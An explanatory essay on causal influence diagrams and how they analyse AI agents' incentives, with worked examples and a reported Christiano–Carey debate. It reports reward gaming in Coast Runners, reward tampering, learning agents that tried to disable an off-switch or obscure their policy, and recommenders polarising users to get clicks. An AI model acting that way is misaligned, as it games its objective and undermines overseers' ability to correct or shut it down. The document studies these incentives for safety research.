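# What causal influence diagrams could be used for in AI safety

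## What is a causal influence diagram?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables of three kinds, and its arrows run from causes to effects. The environment determines the value of a chance node, an agent chooses the value of a decision node, and the agent tries to maximise the value of a utility node. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Since 2019, a group of researchers, many of them at DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and the University of Oxford, have used these diagrams to work out what an AI system trained towards a given objective would have reason to learn about or influence.

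Causal influence diagrams are relevant to AI safety because objectives are hard to write down correctly. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, mentions an agent in the racing game Coast Runners that learned to raise its score by repeatedly collecting power-ups instead of finishing the track. Such behaviour is easy to explain afterwards, but a diagram would be useful if it exposed the problem before training, using little more than a description of what earns reward and what the agent can affect. It is still unclear whether this makes any real system safer.

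### Causal graphs and interventions

Without its decision and utility nodes, a causal influence diagram is an ordinary causal graph, the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Carey explains these graphs with a sprinkler and a lawn. Let S = 1 mean that the sprinkler is running and H = 1 that the grass is healthy. The graph has two nodes and one arrow, S → H. The arrow means that if somebody intervened to turn the sprinkler on or off, the health of the grass could change. The reverse does not hold, since laying fresh turf will not start the sprinkler. S is a parent of H because an arrow runs directly from S to H. A node's descendants are all the nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

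The arrows may not form a loop, which is why such a graph's full name is "directed acyclic graph". Many real processes look circular, as when a gardener sees brown grass and turns on the water, and the grass recovers. The usual way to draw such a process is to give each moment its own node (grass today, sprinkler tonight, grass tomorrow).

Suppose somebody has watched the garden for long enough to know how often each combination occurs. In Carey's example the joint probabilities are these:

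| | Grass unhealthy (H = 0) | Grass healthy (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler off (S = 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sprinkler on (S = 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose a visitor observes that the grass is healthy. The grass is healthy with probability 0.5, and the probability that it is healthy and the sprinkler is on is 0.45, so P(S = 1 | H = 1) = 0.9. If the visitor instead replaces the lawn with healthy turf, that is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl writes this as do(H = 1). Laying new turf gives no information about the sprinkler, so P(S = 1 | do(H = 1)) = P(S = 1) = 0.5. In the direction of the arrow, from sprinkler to grass, observing and intervening give the same result in this example. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 whether the visitor turns the sprinkler on or sees that it is already on.

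The table alone does not establish that the sprinkler's probability under do(H = 1) is 0.5. The joint distribution can be factored as P(s) P(h | s) or as P(h) P(s | h), and both reproduce the table exactly. An intervention removes the factor for the variable being set and keeps the other. With the first factorization, do(H = 1) removes P(h | s), and the sprinkler's probability stays at 0.5. With the second, it removes P(h), and the sprinkler's probability becomes P(s | h), which is 0.9. The second answer would be right in a garden where a device inspected the lawn and watered only healthy grass. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two gardens, because both produce the same table. We have to learn which way the arrow points from experiments or from knowing how sprinklers work.

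The rule extends to graphs of any size. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses Pearl's example of a burglar alarm that a small earthquake can also set off. The alarm leads the security company to call. The graph gives the factors P(burglar), P(earthquake), P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) and P(call | alarm), and their product is the joint distribution. Setting off the alarm by hand removes the third factor, which makes a call likely without making a burglar any more likely. Missing arrows matter as much as drawn ones. Because no arrow runs from earthquake to call, an earthquake can affect the call only through the alarm.

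### Decisions, utilities and information links

Carey turns the lawn example into a decision problem by giving control of the sprinkler to an agent that wants healthy grass. S becomes a decision node, and he adds a utility node U that equals 1 when the grass is healthy and 0 otherwise. He removes only the probability that the sprinkler is on, because a decision node has no probabilities until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing based on what it observes. The policy "always on" has an expected utility of 0.9, and "always off" has 0.1.

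Decisions are usually drawn as squares, utilities as diamonds, and chance nodes as circles or rounded boxes. A utility node takes numerical values and has no outgoing arrows. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link. It means that the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses, though its policy may ignore that value. In an example from Everitt and Ortega's 2019 paper, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system cannot measure activity and sees only a step count from a fitness tracker. So activity has arrows to the step count and to fitness, the step count has an information link to the recommendation, and the recommendation has an arrow to fitness. Activity has no link to the recommendation,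 so any policy can only use the step count as a proxy for it.

The same paper relates the two types of graph to a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A plain causal graph corresponds to the "physical stance", in which a system evolves according to laws, while an influence diagram corresponds to the "intentional stance", in which part of the system is an agent striving for something. Anyone who marks a node as a decision is therefore claiming that the system under study contains an agent.

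### A one-step decision process

The standard small example comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the state of the world at each step and takes an action, and the world then moves to a new state that brings a reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw one step with four nodes. The starting state S1 and the next state S2 are chance nodes, the action A1 is a decision node, and the reward R2 is a utility node. The agent could be, for example, a controller that can switch a room's heater on or off.

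The first arrow, S1 → A1, is an information link, because the controller reads the room's temperature from a thermometer before it acts. The arrow S1 → S2 is there because a room's temperature in an hour depends on its temperature now. A1 → S2 represents the effect of the heater, and S2 → R2 shows that the reward depends on how warm the room ends up.

There is no arrow A1 → R2, so the action affects reward only through the later temperature. The designers would have to add that arrow if they also penalized the controller for using electricity. They would have to add an arrow S1 → R2 if they rewarded the controller for improving on the starting temperature. Small changes in how people define a reward can therefore change the graph.

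According to Everitt, Carey and colleagues, such a diagram specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment, and the limits on its information. It includes no quantities. The arrow A1 → S2 does not show whether the device heats or cools, or how strongly, and S2 → R2 does not show which temperatures earn reward. The same four arrows would fit an air conditioner or a single move in a board game.

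Leaving the numbers out of the diagram is useful because any conclusion that follows from the arrows alone holds whatever the numbers are. For instance, no path leads from A1 to S1, so no controller of this form can influence the starting temperature, whatever the physics of the room. Other conclusions are weaker, because arrows can show that an influence is possible without showing that it exists. Everitt and colleagues judge that the arrows are often enough to infer important aspects of an agent's incentives, and that this is often impossible with less information than a CID contains.

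### Adding functions and probabilities

To calculate what an agent should do, one has to supply the quantities. The fullest way of doing so is a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

- G is a causal influence diagram whose variables each take finitely many values. (The paper calls chance nodes "structure nodes".)
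- E is a set of background variables, one for each node, which stand for everything that the diagram does not model.
- F is a set of functions, one for each node except the decisions. Each function fixes the value of its node exactly, given the node's parents and its background variable.
- P is a probability distribution over the background variables, which must be independent of one another.

All the randomness in the model comes from E. The independence condition means that two nodes may not share a hidden cause. If the weather affects both the sprinkler and the grass, for example, the weather must be a node in the diagram.

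The decision D is the only node without a function, and the policy supplies one. A policy π is a function from the values of D's parents Pa(D), which are the agent's observations, and D's own background variable to the values of D. The background variable lets the agent randomise. Adding π makes the model an ordinary causal model, in which every variable has a probability distribution. If 𝒰 is the sum of the utility nodes, the policy's expected utility E_π[𝒰] is the average of 𝒰 under that distribution. An optimal policy is one that maximises E_π[𝒰].

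In the one-step process, where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and r(s′) is the reward in the later state s′, this becomes

E_π[R2] = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) r(s′).

Suppose the room starts cold or mild with equal probability, and the reward is 1 if it ends up comfortable and 0 if not. With the heater on, a cold room becomes comfortable with probability 0.9, but a mild room often overheats and is comfortable with probability only 0.3. With the heater off, the probabilities are 0.2 for a cold room and 0.8 for a mild one. "Always on" then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and "always off" has 0.5. Heating only when the room is mild gives 0.25. The optimal policy is to heat only when the room is cold, which gives 0.85. Removing the thermometer would remove the information link S1 → A1. The controller could then no longer tell whether the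 room was cold or mild, and its highest possible expected utility would be 0.6.

The example has one decision, and the theorems of the 2021 paper are also restricted to diagrams with one decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is still enough to model supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), and that a process of many steps also fits if one treats the choice of the whole policy as the single decision.

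The model needs exact functions because the conditional probabilities used in the calculation above are enough for interventions but not for counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Carey shows this with two models of the lawn, whose proportions are changed slightly here so that both match the table above. In the first model, 90 per cent of lawns are healthy only when watered, and the other 10 per cent are healthy only when left dry. In the second, 80 per cent are healthy only when watered, 10 per cent are always healthy, and 10 per cent always die. In both models, the probability of healthy grass is 0.9 with the sprinkler turned on and 0.1 with it turned off, so no experiment on the sprinkler can tell them apart. But they differ on whether a lawn that is healthy would have been healthy had somebody turned the sprinkler on. The probability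 is 0.9 in the first model, since the lawn may be one that is healthy only when dry, and 1 in the second.

Whether a system would have treated an applicant differently if the applicant had been of another race is a counterfactual question. Carey acknowledges that critics object to counterfactual quantities because they rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle.

### From decision aid to prediction

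Influence diagrams were used long before they were applied to AI. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) says that the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute first used them in 1973, on a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to see whether the agency should put more intelligence resources there, and tried to measure what its information was worth. Miller, who worked on the project, invented the notation, and Ronald Howard came up with the name.

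Howard and Matheson's founding paper on influence diagrams dates from 1984. The abstract of its reprint, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), presents the diagram as a formal description that computers can process and people without technical training can understand. Influence diagrams took over from decision trees, which need a separate branch for every possible course of events and soon grow too large to handle.

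The purpose of influence diagrams was to help someone make a decision. In one textbook example, an oil prospector must choose whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill at a site. The analyst draws the two decisions, the unknown volume of oil, the test result and the payoffs, and computes the best plan. Bielza and colleagues describe the probabilities and utilities in such a diagram as the decision-maker's beliefs and preferences.

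*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) extended the diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Game theorists usually draw a game as a tree of moves, but Koller and Milch objected that this hides much of the game's structure. In a sale, for example, a shop sets a price knowing its stock but not how much the customer wants the product, while the customer knows the price but not the stock. The diagram shows what each of them knows by which information links are present.

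The older diagrams were only partly causal. As Carey notes, they represented the effects of decisions but not the effects of intervening on any other variable. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid gave them a fully causal interpretation, including a version with deterministic functions that he called a functional influence diagram and that is now called a SCIM. Dawid (2014) prefers an approach to causality without deterministic relationships of this kind, which he finds more straightforward both philosophically and mathematically.

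Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind brought the diagrams to AI in a March 2019 paper. They reasoned that an agent's objective and environment together give it secondary objectives, which they called incentives. Informally, an agent has an incentive to learn or influence something if doing so would help it achieve its goal. An agent that plays the video game Pong has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, and to find out where that is. They wanted designers to be able to read incentives off the graph and see, for example, whether a reinforcement learning agent had reason to take control of the mechanism that computes its reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) then introduced SCIMs to make the definitions more exact.

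In their 2021 paper, Everitt and Carey describe the change as an inversion of perspective. The prospector's diagram represents his own beliefs, and its optimal policy is advice to him. For an AI system, an outside analyst usually draws the diagram, basing the environment on the analyst's own beliefs and the utility node on the training objective. The analyst then treats the optimal policy as a forecast of what the trained system will do. This forecast can be wrong even if the calculations are correct, because training may stop well short of the optimum or produce a system that acts on different assumptions about cause and effect from those in the diagram.

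## What three uses have been proposed for these diagrams?

An AI system may not share the causal assumptions of the analyst studying it, so anyone who hopes to make a system safer with a diagram must choose whether to depict the system's causal model or the analyst's. Researchers have proposed uses for both kinds of diagram, and a third use that does not depend on a diagram of any particular system.

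A news app that learns to maximise clicks may recommend articles that change readers' opinions, which in turn affect what they click on. Researchers could use elicitation to find out whether the app will manipulate its readers, which means recovering the system's own causal model from its behaviour, internals or answers. Another method is mapping, in which the designers draw the app's environment themselves and look for variables that the app would gain by influencing. Researchers can also study the incentives of such systems in general, so that people make better decisions about AI even if nobody draws a diagram of this app.

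This division sorts proposals from many papers and discussions, and some authors have made more than one of them. The three uses differ in what they require and in what would make them a success:

| | Elicitation | Mapping | General understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose model does the diagram depict? | The AI system's own | The designers' model of the system's environment | A researcher's model of a simplified or typical case |
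| What must people know to draw it? | How the trained system behaves when conditions change, what it represents internally, or what it answers | The training objective, what the system observes, and how its environment works | The rough structure of the case |
| Who acts on it? | Developers and auditors who decide whether to trust the system | Designers who choose the objective and the training method | Researchers, designers, regulators and the public |
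| What would count as success? | The recovered model predicts what the system does in new situations | Designers change the system because of the diagram, and it behaves more safely | People make better decisions about AI than they otherwise would have |

Elicitation makes sense only if the system has a causal model to recover. The Causal Incentives Working Group says one of its papers shows that agents need a causal understanding of the world to minimise harm reliably when conditions change. If theorems of this kind apply to real systems, the more capable ones should have such a model.

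Mapping requires less access to the system. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* that people can study how incentives shape an agent's behaviour without fully understanding its internal workings. Designers can also draw a map before training the system. In *Discovering Agents*, Zac Kenton (2022) presents causal influence diagrams as a source of better designs as well as warnings. For instance, the designers of the news app might look for an objective that rewards engagement without rewarding manipulation.

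*Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (2023) is the fullest statement of the hopes for general understanding. In it, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues say they want a theory of agency that would show designers which kinds of agent are possible and which configurations are especially risky. They think it may help regulators decide what to look out for and what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. They also hope it will help individuals understand what they want to preserve in their dealings with AI systems, and help society decide how to treat systems that might deserve moral consideration. Success at any of this would be hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a regulator would have decided without the theory.

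### Christiano's doubts and Carey's answers

In the spring of 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on training AI systems from human feedback, held a public question-and-answer session titled *AMA* ("ask me anything"). A participant asked how valuable he found several mathematical approaches to AI safety, including the work on causal incentives. Christiano warned that his thoughts were half-baked and that he did not know some of the work well. He thought it was a good idea to analyse the incentives of reinforcement learning systems that people deploy, and that the work could help reinforcement learning researchers think about such questions formally and reach correct conclusions. But he had three doubts about whether it could replace or complement other work on safety.

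He first questioned whether developers could use the framework as a filter to reject every system with a dangerous incentive. Even if the framework covered every incentive, he expected most systems that people want to deploy to have problematic control incentives, meaning incentives to influence something they should leave alone. Ryan Carey agreed that nobody could remove control incentives for all variables. (An agent that gained nothing by influencing anything would have no reason to do its job.) Carey's more modest goal was to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive to influence them or why this is impossible under realistic assumptions. He thought a proof of impossibility could justify putting resources into learning-based approaches instead. Such a proof would help by changing what researchers work on, not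 by making any existing design safer, so this part of his answer defends general understanding more than mapping.

Christiano also argued that if deployed systems will have dangerous incentives anyway, their developers need to know in detail how the systems respond to those incentives, or at least exactly what the incentives are. It was less clear to him that developers who knew this would also need a general framework. Carey took this as a request for more specific quantities than the arrows supply, since safety may depend on which choice brings about which outcome. He and his colleagues had privately discussed statements of the form "setting decision D to d causes variable A to take the value a". In the news app, these could separate recommendations that inform readers from those that enrage them.

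That answers only part of the objection, because Christiano had also asked how actual agents respond. A more exact diagram would still predict only optimal behaviour. Finding out how actual agents respond requires studying the trained system. Elicitation is one way to do that, though neither man mentioned it.

Christiano also thought the framework could not assure safety because it missed too many incentives. In his example, agent A predicts the world and agent B optimises A's predictions about B's own actions. Together they have an incentive to manipulate the world that the formalism could not easily express. Carey conceded that there were gaps and said his group had begun to study influence that arises as a side effect. Tom Everitt, who also replied, was "pretty confident" that a theory of incentives for several agents would deal with the example. The following year, Kenton discussed a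 similar system, in which an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic" that predicts their reward, and wrote that a suitable incentive concept for several agents still had to be developed.

Carey said that he basically agreed with Christiano on the facts but disagreed about how promising they made the research. He admitted that the group had not engaged much with safety problems in the previous year, partly because the projects had to fit into people's doctorates. Christiano was somewhat more excited about Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory. He did not expect to apply those algorithms directly to alignment either, but thought that researchers might learn something useful while solving its problems. He was therefore open to indirect benefits, but expected more of them from learning theory than from influence diagrams.

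Carey's 2024 thesis takes up two of his answers. He defines impact incentives, which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence is a means to utility or a side effect. He also studies the shutdown button, using diagrams he calls shutdown games. In these games, an obedient and cautious AI system is guaranteed not to harm its human overseer if the overseer is vigilant. This is close to the kind of result he had promised Christiano, but it does not show how to build a system with those properties. The thesis is conceptual and theoretical, and Carey states that it includes no experiments on AI systems.

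### A language for describing AI systems

Researchers in the programme have often described the diagrams as a language. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses them to compare proposals for building safe advanced AI. Two of these are reward modelling, in which a system learns from human feedback what to treat as reward, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers a person's preferences from their actions. Both are meant to teach an agent what a user wants, but their inventors described them with different concepts, which makes it hard to see how they differ. Drawing them in the same notation should make the assumptions behind each easier to see.

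Responding to an online request for comments on the paper, one reader argued that each box in such a diagram stands for a complicated function, and that the contents of the boxes usually contain far more information about an AI system than the connections between them. He also argued that different people may divide a system into boxes differently, so that their diagrams cannot be compared. He cited the paper's diagrams of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and of iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training a system step by step on the answers of people who have AI assistance. He added that the text may be a better choice than a diagram if readers have to study the text to understand the diagram.

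A co-author of the paper replied that the two proposals differ in this way. The first says only that the system somehow infers preferences from actions, while the second gives a fairly detailed training procedure, and anyone who tries to draw both will notice the difference. He had also tried diagrams of information flow, but they seemed to lack the exact formal meaning that causal graphs have. The reader granted these points but contrasted the paper with a design in which a game-playing agent's program includes an influence diagram, which it uses to model other players. The reader suggested that the safety researchers were using their diagrams in a more "communicative / metaphorical way".

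Calling the diagrams "metaphorical" is too strong, since anyone can check what follows from the arrows. The reader's objection about the boxes is harder to answer, because a diagram can have a formal meaning and still use the wrong variables.

Two years later, the programme's stated aim was still largely to improve communication. Everitt and colleagues hoped that a precise and widely applicable language based on the diagrams would help researchers reason about how design and training shape an agent's behaviour, and build on one another's work. Their example was a set of proposals against reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. Researchers had developed these proposals without formal causal analysis, but the diagrams showed that they all avoid the bad incentive by cutting causal links. The diagrams also exposed drawbacks, since some of the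 proposals leave the agent with no incentive to learn more about what people want, and others require it to infer a variable it can never observe.

Everitt put the point more strongly in 2022, after a reader of Kenton's post asked how much computation it would take to work out a causal graph for a real agent. He answered that the main value of the work was "conceptual clarification" and that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms for causal inference existed. He later called this slightly too strong. He explained that being able in principle to detect an agent by experiment matters, because it gives the concepts a definite meaning even if nobody runs the experiment.

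Everitt made his 2023 statement in reply to a commenter's objection about variables. The commenter imagined a sprinkler whose sensor turns the water on only when it detects a violet cube on the lawn. The gardener puts out a cube painted with a fine mixture of red and blue, which looks violet to him but not to the sensor, and the grass dies. The commenter worried that an AI system might likewise divide the world into variables that differ from ours. Everitt agreed that this could become a problem with superintelligent systems, but said that every language has it, including English. He suspected that people hold causal models to a higher standard because a formal language seems as if it could connect directly with a computer program. Partly because causality does not solve this problem, he and his colleagues were mostly using it "as a descriptive language" for talking precisely about AI systems.

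The sprinkler example poses a bigger problem for elicitation than for a descriptive language. Two researchers who disagree about "violet" can discuss what they mean and agree on a measurement. Someone who recovers a causal model from an AI system has to work out what the model's variables refer to, and may give one a familiar name that doesn't fit.

### How the uses depend on one another

Suppose auditors overcome this difficulty and establish that the news app has a model in which recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. They still don't know whether the app will try to change anyone's opinions, because a research tool designed only to forecast public opinion could have the same model and no incentive to change anything. The auditors also need to identify the app's decision and utility nodes before they can analyse its incentives with the same methods that designers apply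 to a map.

Another commenter on the 2019 paper warned against taking the utility node from the training objective. The paper had claimed that deployed agents appear to optimise the reward they were trained on, but the commenter noted that the objective one would infer from a trained agent's behaviour is often different. The author who replied accepted the point and said that they should probably weaken the claim.

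Mapping depends in turn on what elicitation is supposed to discover, namely the system's own assumptions about cause and effect. Everitt and colleagues report a case in which these do not always match the map. They studied agents whose user can interrupt them or override their actions, and compared several learning algorithms in small simulated worlds:

- Black-box optimisation, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that score well, takes every causal path to reward into account. It tried to disable the off-switch and also to obscure its policy.
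- Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best action will always follow, so it ignores the possibility that the user will step in. It did neither of these things.
- A version of an algorithm called SARSA, which learns from the actions that are actually carried out, tried to disable the off-switch but did not obscure its policy.

A diagram of the environment alone would have been the same for all three algorithms. Everitt and colleagues drew a separate diagram for each one, and could explain the differences because each algorithm's update rule shows which causal effects it ignores. If the training algorithm does not show what a system has learned to assume, designers would have to examine the trained system to know whether their diagram applies.

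A diagram can help auditors decide what to examine in a large system, which may represent more variables than they can investigate. If the designers' diagram shows that the news app could gain clicks by changing users' opinions, the auditors know to look for a representation of opinions and to test whether the app's recommendations depend on it.

General understanding doesn't require a diagram of any particular system, but people still learn from worked examples, and they learn the wrong lesson from a badly drawn one. Kenton shows that a plausible diagram of an actor-critic system, with the critic as the only agent, leads to the wrong conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its reward, so a regulator who had learned from that diagram would look for danger in the wrong place.

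## How does a diagram of the environment show which variables matter?

To help people decide where in a diagram to look for danger, Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper sets out four properties that a variable can have in a problem with one decision. Value of information and response incentives concern what the agent would use as information, while value of control and instrumental control incentives concern what it would influence. Each property has an exact definition, based on a structural causal influence model with all its functions and probabilities, and a graphical criterion that people can apply using only the arrows.

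Their safety example is a content recommender that earns utility from clicks, much like the news app. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests without using polarising posts to make the user's clicks easier to get. The diagram has five nodes and six arrows:

- Original opinions → model of original opinions. The system has an estimate of what the user thinks.
- Model of original opinions → posts. This is the only information link, so the system chooses posts knowing its estimate but not the opinions themselves.
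- Original opinions → influenced opinions, and posts → influenced opinions. What the user thinks afterwards depends on what they thought before and on what they read.
- Posts → clicks, and influenced opinions → clicks. Clicks are the utility node.

### Which observations are worth having

A variable X has value of information if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by observing X before it chooses. With D as the decision, the amount is

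VoI(X) = (max_π E_π[𝒰] with the link X → D) − (max_π E_π[𝒰] without it).

Carey illustrates this with a player who scores 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 for a wrong guess. A player who cannot see the coin can expect 0.5, and one who can see it gets 1, so the coin's value of information is 0.5. The heater controller's thermometer has a value of information of 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25. The definition excludes variables that the decision affects, because an information link from one of them to the decision would create a cycle.

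The graphical criterion relies on d-separation, a test of whether one variable can still carry information about another once somebody knows a set of variables Z. Information can travel against the arrows as well as along them, since an effect is evidence of its cause. Z blocks a path between two variables if the path contains either of the following:

- A chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, with B in Z. Somebody who already knows that the burglar alarm rang learns nothing more about the security company's call from hearing of an earthquake.
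- A collider A → B ← C, with neither B nor any descendant of B in Z. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated as long as nobody knows whether the alarm rang. Once the owner knows that it did, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. A call from the security company has the same effect, because the call is a descendant of the alarm.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every model with that graph.

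To apply the criterion to X, the analyst first draws the link X → D if it is missing. The arrows then rule out any value of information exactly when

X ⟂ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X},

that is, when the decision and its other observations d-separate X from the utility nodes downstream of the decision. An observation that meets this condition is "nonrequisite", because the agent can ignore it at no cost.

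The recommender has no useless observation, so Everitt and colleagues illustrate the condition with a university's grade predictor. In their hypothetical cohort, an applicant's race affects which high school they attended, the school affects their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender has no effect on grades. The predictor's inputs are the applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is its accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

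Gender is nonrequisite. Z blocks the path gender → prediction → accuracy because it contains the prediction, which is the decision. In the longer path gender → prediction ← high school → education → grade → accuracy, the prediction is a collider, and having it in Z opens the path there. But the high school is also in Z and blocks the path. The high school is requisite because nothing in Z blocks the path high school → education → grade → accuracy.

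The analyst gets the diagram's "minimal reduction" by deleting every nonrequisite information link, which here means the arrow from gender to the prediction. There is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining links, and two of the other criteria depend on this.

### What the decision responds to

A policy responds to X if intervening on X could change the agent's decision. Formally, let ε be one setting of all the background variables, D(ε) the decision under that setting, and D_x(ε) the decision under the same setting after the intervention do(X = x). The policy responds to X if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and ε. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

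The agent cannot revise its policy when the intervention happens. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, a gardener who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast. His decision responds to changes in the forecast, and to changes in the weather if the forecast reflects them. He also knows whether his newspaper has arrived, but has no reason to let that affect his decision.

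A response incentive on X is possible if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. In the grade predictor, such a path runs from race through high school to the prediction. No such path starts at gender, because the minimal reduction removes the useless link.

A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if changing a person's attribute, and whatever else about them would change as a result, never changes the probability of any decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. In their example, a predictor takes gender as an input, so it could treat applicants unfairly by gender, but its objective gives it no incentive to. It does have an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not an input.

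An engineer who checks only for value of information can overlook a variable the system already responds to, such as race in this diagram. Race has no value of information here, because a predictor that already knows the high school would learn nothing further from it. If the university stops showing the predictor the high school, race can have value of information, because it would help predict the grade, but there can be no response incentive on it, because no path leads from race to the prediction. With a shutdown button, the designers want the system to respond, so the concern is that it might not.

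### What the agent would influence

Value of control is the gain in expected utility if the agent could also decide how X behaves. Let g be a new function for X, which may use only X's existing parents and background variable. X has value of control if

max_{π, g} E_π[𝒰_g] > max_π E_π[𝒰],

where 𝒰_g is the utility when X follows g. A player who cannot see the coin but may place it heads up gains 0.5 by doing so, the same amount as from seeing it.

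A diagram allows value of control for a variable X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. Mr Jones might value controlling the weather. He might also value controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate. The diagram doesn't allow value of control for the newspaper's arrival. Its only directed path to the lawn runs through his decision, and the minimal reduction removes the information link from the newspaper to that decision because it is useless.

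The first paper on incentives in causal influence diagrams used the concept of value of control, which ignores whether the agent can influence the variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) thought this concept overstated the incentives that shape behaviour. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, they point out that a chess program would always value control over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could do nothing to bring it about.

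Their replacement, now called the instrumental control incentive, counts only influence that runs through the agent's own decision. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent chose d, and let 𝒰(X_d) be the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the decision actually made. An instrumental control incentive on X is present if, for some observations pa_D and some alternative decision d, every optimal policy π* satisfies

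E_π*[𝒰(X_d) | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[𝒰 | pa_D].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing only the first copy changes expected utility, the agent has the incentive.

The incentive is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In Mr Jones's case, the grass meets this criterion but the weather does not, because his sprinkler does not affect the weather.

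### Sound and complete criteria

All four criteria are sound and complete. A criterion is sound if any incentive it rules out for a graph is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the arrows alone, so any incentive it does not rule out is present in at least one model with that graph.

A model with a control incentive on X is easy to build if a path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under choice 0, the utility would fall to 0, so there is a control incentive on X.

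Completeness for value of information took longer to settle. If the known variables do not d-separate X from utility, X may be statistically related to utility, but it doesn't follow that observing X would help an agent choose better. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, and Everitt and colleagues believe their own is the first correct one.

The criteria can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. When the arrows "admit" an incentive, it is present in at least one environment that fits those arrows, which may not be the environment in which the system operates.

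### The recommender with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the recommender can show every user either balanced or polarising posts. Balanced posts leave 10 per cent of users polarised, and polarising posts leave 60 per cent. Every user clicks on a balanced post with probability 0.5. Moderate users click on a polarising post with probability 0.45, and polarised users with probability 0.8.

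Balanced posts then bring 0.50 expected clicks per user. Polarising posts bring 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.66, so an optimal recommender shows those. We can test for a control incentive on influenced opinions by keeping the polarising posts but holding opinions as they would have been under balanced posts. Expected clicks fall to 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.485. This differs from 0.66, so the control incentive is present. It is also below the 0.50 that balanced posts bring, so the polarising posts are worth showing only because they change people's opinions.

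To illustrate the other concepts, assume also that the 10 per cent are users who were polarised from the start and stay so whatever they read, and that polarising posts convert five in nine of the rest. Polarising posts are then the best choice for both kinds of user. They bring 0.8 expected clicks from a user who was already polarised and about 0.64 from one who was moderate, against 0.5 for balanced posts. Knowing a user's original opinions would not change the choice of posts, so those opinions have no value of information, although the diagram's arrows allow it.

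The two opinion variables have value of control. If the recommender could make everyone polarised, either at the start or after reading, it would get 0.8 clicks per user instead of 0.66.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible, but 0 here | Possible, but absent here | Possible, and 0.14 here | Impossible |
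| Model of original opinions | Possible, but 0 here | Possible, but absent here | Possible, but 0 here | Impossible |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined, as they follow the decision | Impossible | Possible, and 0.14 here | Possible, and present here |

Only the last column separates the opinions that the recommender can change from the ones that it would merely like to change. (Clicks also carry a control incentive, as any utility node does that the agent can usefully affect.)

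Whether the recommender also *intends* to polarise people depends on the definition of intent, and Carey compares two. Under the older definition, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the polarisation is intended if balanced posts would have done as well had the polarisation been guaranteed anyway. Here they would not have, because polarised users click on balanced posts with probability only 0.5, so the polarisation is not intended. Under Carey's own "subtractive" definition, the polarisation is intended if polarising posts would have lost their advantage had opinions stayed as balanced posts leave them. They would have, so the polarisation is intended. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, so this disagreement cannot be seen from the arrows.

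### Influence as a side effect

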